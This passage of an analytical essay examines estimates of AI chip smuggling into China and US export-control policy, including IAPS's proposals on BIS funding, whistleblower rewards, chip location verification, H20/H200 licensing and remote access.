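|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Sellers in China | 38 to 150 |
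| Small orders | Chips per seller each month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Cloud fronts | Companies involved | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud fronts | Chips each company buys in a year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud fronts | Share of those chips sent to China | 40% to 99% |

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that small orders were the only route smugglers used on a large scale, a 20% chance that they used both routes on that scale, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The small orders therefore matter most, and their total is the number of sellers multiplied by the average sales per seller.

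Some evidence supports the number of sellers. *The Wall Street Journal* found about 70 advertising online in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Sales per seller are much less certain. The average in news reports was about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. Grunewald and Fist use this as the bottom of their range, reasoning that a few sellers handle far more, given that some single orders exceeded 2,000 chips.

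That choice largely determines the result. The geometric middle of the two ranges is about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median. With the average from news reports, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 a year. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that journalists may have missed the biggest operations or may have noticed unusually big ones. They also expect their method to understate how difficult smuggling is, because it concentrates on ways that large operations could succeed.

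They put the plausible range for 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips and think the true number was more likely than not above 100,000. That is a fair reading of the simulation. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is too strong a claim when the range starts at 10,000.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 (with a range of 1 to 40%) and 6% of the inference compute (1 to 30%). The difference comes mainly from the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed. Grunewald and Fist assume that developers can use 80% of an H20's peak speed for inference but only 12% of an H100's, which makes the two chips nearly equal for that purpose. For training, they assume 60% for the H20 and 40% for the H100, so an H20 provides only about a fifth as much usable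 compute as an H100.

In a 2025 AI Policy Bulletin article, *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, Grunewald argued that the United States should "strengthen, not weaken" its controls, starting by ending widespread smuggling. Smuggling on the scale of 140,000 chips can reasonably be called widespread. But by his own estimate, most of the compute China acquired in 2024 came by other routes, so the article's title overstates smuggling's share.

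### Epoch AI's larger estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This isn't directly comparable to the earlier paper's 140,000, because Grunewald and Fist counted chips in one year, whereas Epoch AI measured total computing power through the end of 2025. Epoch AI also published a comparison in matching units.

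| Median estimate | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | no estimate | 480,000 |

The two estimates for 2024 are fairly close. Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s or the later H200s and fewer were A100s. Most of the total comes from 2025, when smugglers moved more chips, about half of them Blackwells by Epoch AI's estimate.

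Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales in China. For the first, it collected public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for error and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers by the sales of each, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and got 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000.

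Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers, according to Bloomberg, held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. Its median guess is 25%, drawing on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80%.

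The agreement between Epoch AI and Grunewald and Fist is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI took the range for sellers and much of the range for sales from the earlier paper. It also thanks both men for their feedback. The estimate based on exports is more independent, and it also suggests hundreds of thousands of chips.

Trade records provide a separate check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the 2,400-chip order, the gap would pay for about 64,000 chips. That is well short of the median, but it covers only one country, and trade records can differ for reasons other than smuggling. Researchers can document far fewer chips individually. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates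 illicit networks, identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

### Can leaky controls still work?

Grunewald and Fist write that the controls "are not currently working as intended" but "still significantly constrain Chinese companies". Both can be true, because controls that don't work as intended can still leave China with fewer chips than it would have had if Nvidia could sell there freely.

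Epoch AI estimates that Chinese organisations had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding its median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to nearly 1.9 million. But Epoch AI also puts the smuggled chips at only 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies that China's total was under a tenth. Even at the top of the range, where most of China's compute would be smuggled, its share of the world total would be about an eighth. These figures leave out remote access, which US rules generally still permitted when Epoch AI was writing in April 2026, so Chinese companies could use more compute than this.

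A small share does not prove that the controls caused the shortage, since American companies also spend far more on chips. The smuggling is better evidence, because buyers had little reason to take the risk while the H800 was legal and began smuggling on a large scale once the 2023 rule banned it. That suggests the rule deprived them of something they could not easily replace.

Prices are harder to reconcile with this. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. If chips were very scarce in China, smugglers should be able to charge far more. Grunewald and Fist use a markup of 30% in one calculation, and Epoch AI mentions resale at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For a rich lab, paying 30% more for a few thousand chips is an inconvenience. The controls would be a serious obstacle only if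 the lab could not buy the next hundred thousand at close to that price.

Amodei argued that smugglers might be able to hide $1 billion worth of chips, but not $100 billion. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved $2.5 billion, and prosecutors found it, but no smuggling on record approaches $100 billion.

Leaks matter more if the aim is to hold back one lab. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and a well-connected company can still find a few thousand more during a national shortage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI and that smuggling is only part of the reason.

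The defence also risks becoming impossible to refute, because its supporters can credit the controls when Chinese models lag and blame smuggling when they catch up. The Blackwell reports fit this pattern because, if true, they would show both that enforcement failed and that DeepSeek still wanted the best American chips. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese-made chips would be much harder to explain away. DeepSeek has moved in that direction by supporting Huawei's Ascend chips, a subject SemiAnalysis examined in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* in October 2026. However, a model trained on Nvidia's chips can also run on Huawei's.

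## What IAPS asked for and what Washington did

IAPS made its main requests less than eight weeks after R1 came out, in response to a call for comments from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on its planned AI Action Plan. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), dated 14 March, IAPS wrote that DeepSeek's success "resulted from insufficient controls established in 2022", not from a failure of the current ones. It also explained, as Covino and Delaney had not, that a country short of chips has to choose between research and deployment because serving users takes so much of an AI company's compute. IAPS expected the controls to affect deployment at once and development only later.

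On 16 April the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report that proposed similar remedies. The committee's leaders also demanded answers from Nvidia about DeepSeek's use of its chips (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025).

| Subject | IAPS, 14 March 2025 | Select Committee, 16 April 2025 |
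|---|---|---|
| H20 | Control it and equivalent chips | Control it and other chips that do well in training or inference |
| BIS | Put it in charge of a joint task force, with help from the intelligence agencies | Give it more money |
| Whistleblowers | Reward them from violators' penalties | Reward them with a share of the penalties |
| Chip location | Study whether verification is feasible | Require it for exports to countries where smuggling is likely |
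| Remote access | Make cloud companies report their dealings with Chinese customers | Restrict it |

The committee overstated its evidence on chips. It wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export" to China. The count comes from SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek could have legally bought all of those chips except the H100s. The committee also said that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline it cited says only that media had linked the fraud case to Nvidia chips.

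### More money and staff for BIS

The simplest proposal is to strengthen weak enforcement by giving BIS more money. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 the bureau had a budget of $191 million and one officer to investigate violations across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Many of the suspected smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, wrote *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*, which IAPS describes as a call for Congress to increase the bureau's funding.

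BIS has since received a 23% increase in its 2026 appropriation, which would bring its budget to about $235 million. The Trump administration requested $450 million for 2027. Grunewald and Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even this would fully close the gap, so they prefer methods that rely on exporters or private auditors to do much of the checking.

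A bigger budget for BIS would cost little compared with the trade it polices, since the alleged Supermicro scheme alone involved $2.5 billion of chips. But it would not address Chatham House's objection that smuggling is only part of the reason controls fail to slow Chinese AI.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

BIS often does not know where chips end up, but employees of server makers, distributors and data centers may. IAPS wanted the government to pay such people to come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a whistleblower programme modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Grunewald says the SEC programme has awarded more than $2.2 billion.

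According to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill, someone whose original information leads to a penalty of more than $1 million could receive 10–30% of the penalty. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. Informants could be foreign and remain anonymous, and the bill would protect them from retaliation by employers.

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order of H100s, for which the maximum fine would be $240 million and the reward between $24 million and $72 million.

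IAPS says the programme would need no new appropriation, because violators' penalties would go into a fund that pays for rewards and administration. But those penalties now go to the Treasury, so the programme would pay for itself only if it brought in penalties that BIS would otherwise have missed. IAPS thinks this is likely, and the penalty from one successful case against smugglers could exceed the bureau's whole 2025 budget. The fund might grow slowly at first, because although the median annual total since the 2011 fiscal year is $29 million, penalties in one year came to only $2.4 million.

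Grunewald considers several objections. Someone might stage a violation to collect the reward, but the conspirators would lose money overall because the fine is larger than the reward. Employees might exaggerate, or go to the government before telling their employer. The SEC requires informants to swear that their information is true, bars those who file frivolous reports, and rewards people who first raise the matter internally.

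He takes more seriously the problem that many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia. BIS may be unable to collect a fine from them, and without a fine there is no reward. This is a bigger weakness than he suggests in his article. In their simulation, he and Fist treated small orders as the most likely route for large-scale smuggling, so rewards may work worst against the most common kind. They would work better against cases like the alleged Supermicro scheme, which involved employees of a large California company.

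IAPS also points out that Singapore's arrests over $390 million of servers followed an anonymous tip. That shows insiders will talk, although this one apparently did so without the promise of a multimillion-dollar reward.

Grunewald's article of 16 June 2025 came too late to have prompted either the select committee's recommendation of rewards or the Senate bill. The committee made its recommendation two months before the article, and Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill on 10 April, according to *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025), from Senator Warner's office. IAPS's March response preceded both the recommendation and the bill, but it came only 27 days before the bill.

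In July, a Senate panel told the Commerce Department to draw up a framework for such a programme, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Two representatives introduced a House version of the bill in December. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but this one was not among them.

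### Checking where chips are

Whistleblowers can report only what somebody has noticed, but location verification would let the chip's designer or BIS check a chip's location directly. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours a method based on delay. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to return a reply that only it could have signed.

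No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, closer than any part of mainland China. A congested network can also delay the reply from a chip that has not moved. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a failed check is only a reason to investigate.

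IAPS found that designers could probably do this fairly cheaply with software alone. Grunewald and Avellar add that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They suggest using it as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspections are reliable but expensive. Video tours cost less, but a smuggler could stage one or fake the footage with AI.

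The Chip Security Act would turn a version of this into law. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Options include location checks by message and periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger who acknowledges having no legal experience, objects that the text does not require inspections to be random. The objection is sound, since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow or move chips beforehand.

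The chip industry opposed the bill. But Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, who helped write the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report from November 2026. At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, which could support government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though people can still disagree about who should control it.

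Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reject the race that these measures are meant to help the United States win, and argue that it should cooperate with China instead. Verification is the one part of the IAPS programme that could also serve their purpose. Grunewald and Avellar suggest that the same checks could monitor compliance with a future international agreement on AI. China would have to accept the checks, however, and the fact that they were designed to keep chips out of China makes that harder.

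### The H20 and the H200

IAPS's request for H20 controls addressed a badly set limit. The chip was strong at inference, which undercut the institute's argument that China would have to choose between research and deployment. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, the first of its new restrictions on Nvidia's exports, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* reports that Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion.

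The restriction did not last. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that H20 licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal giving the government 15% of the revenue.

In December, Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more memory than the H100 and the same processing power. Washington had never let China buy the H100. BIS announced the rule implementing Trump's decision on 13 January, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It would review licence applications individually for chips with a processing score below 21,000. In October 2023, chips scoring 4,800 or more had required a licence that BIS would normally refuse.

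The rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from American customers. Chinese buyers must screen their own users. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which brings them into the country and allows the government to charge a 25% import tariff. Sales of each model to China may not exceed half of what its maker has sold for use in the United States.

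IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* calls these conditions strict on paper but nearly unenforceable. BIS cannot see chip factories' order books, and it would struggle to find out who was using a server in China. Its main threat would be to stop future sales, which would matter little to a buyer that had already received hundreds of thousands of chips. This is the most convincing part of the memo because it does not depend on a forecast.

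The figures need more care. Using CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), IAPS estimates that the cap would allow 900,000 chips at first and 150,000 more each quarter until American demand shifted to other chips. It equates 900,000 chips with about two years of Chinese production, but the Institute for Progress estimates it cites imply one and a half to four years. IAPS also writes that BIS is giving China "millions" of chips, though on its own figures the cap would take nearly two years to reach two million. It says the sales would double China's access to compute. Epoch AI estimates that China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an extra 900,000 would add about half.

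The case for selling is partly financial. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies $27 billion of sales for American companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that controls also drive Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers, and Villasenor's Brookings article treats Chinese mastery of leading-edge chips as inevitable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

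That argument works only if sales make China less determined to replace American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found no sign that the policy was having this effect. If China will build its own industry anyway, the lost revenue is still a cost of the controls, but selling chips does little to keep China dependent on them in the long run. In the meantime, Chinese factories could not quickly replace 900,000 H200s.

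So far the cap has mattered less than IAPS feared. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). In the previous quarter, it had still earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China.

### Remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "a path of least resistance" around the controls. In March 2025, IAPS asked only that cloud companies report their sales to Chinese customers and verify who those customers were. IAPS has since come to support a government ban on remote access to controlled chips, and it has asked BIS to publish a rule on cloud compute.

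The obstacle was partly legal, because the export rules cover the sale of a chip but, according to IAPS, do not clearly cover renting one over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress in February 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals.

According to IAPS, Chinese developers already rent American compute outside China at the scale leading models need. Even with clear authority over such rentals, BIS would still have to find out who a foreign data center's customers are, and a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a front. The customer checks IAPS proposed in 2025 would help BIS identify those customers.

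The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that limits on renting chips involve a trade-off between national security and commercial competitiveness and innovation. Cloud companies that turned away Chinese customers would lose that business.

### The defence bill

Congress may soon write much of this into law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills had not yet become law.

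| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access and gives Congress 30 days to block other licences |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chip-making machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar rules |

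The package would give Congress a chance to stop individual licences, but it falls short of what IAPS wants because it would not ban the H200.

Opponents object to the chip controls and to their inclusion in the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should keep the controls out of the bill to avoid harming the American industry. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains when they entered the bill in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

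Nvidia had once dismissed a reported smuggling method as far-fetched, but Huang told the Senate committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His prepared statement denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

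### Did IAPS influence any of this?

There is little evidence that IAPS caused any of these decisions. None of the 43 notes in the select committee's report cites the institute's work. Fist testified to Congress on the controls, but he works for the Institute for Progress and CNAS. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025), his paper with Grunewald recommended location checks, whistleblower rewards and private lawsuits against violators, but other researchers and lawmakers had already suggested the location checks.

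The closest match in wording is on location checks. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS made one type of approval for foreign data centers depend on proof that chips had stayed in the right country, and it named delay-based verification as a possible method. That approval was part of the Biden administration's framework of January 2025, about nine months after IAPS had recommended the method. IAPS was not the only group publishing on chip security. Its researcher Onni Aarne had also written on the subject for CNAS, with Fist and Caleb Withers, in January 2024. IAPS later asked the new administration to revise the framework, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the framework.

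The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told the Commerce Department to look into location verification with industry (CMTradeLaw, *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). This is close to the feasibility study that IAPS had requested from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the department. The plan does not cite IAPS, but that proves little about whether it drew on the request, because IAPS's response expressly allowed the government to reuse its text without attribution. The White House also had many other responses to draw on, including the Institute for Progress's response (2025), sent a day after IAPS's.

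IAPS itself lists CNAS, American Compass and the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, among those who also recommended whistleblower rewards. The SEC's programme was also an obvious model for any Senate office. For the H20, the only evidence of IAPS's influence is timing. The administration imposed the licence requirement a month after IAPS asked for it, then reversed it within months.

IAPS's *Compute Policy* page lists two researchers, Cassia King and Maxwell Roberts, who used to work at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Their experience probably makes the institute's proposals more practical and may help it get a hearing. But they moved from BIS to IAPS, so their careers are not evidence that IAPS's ideas reached BIS.
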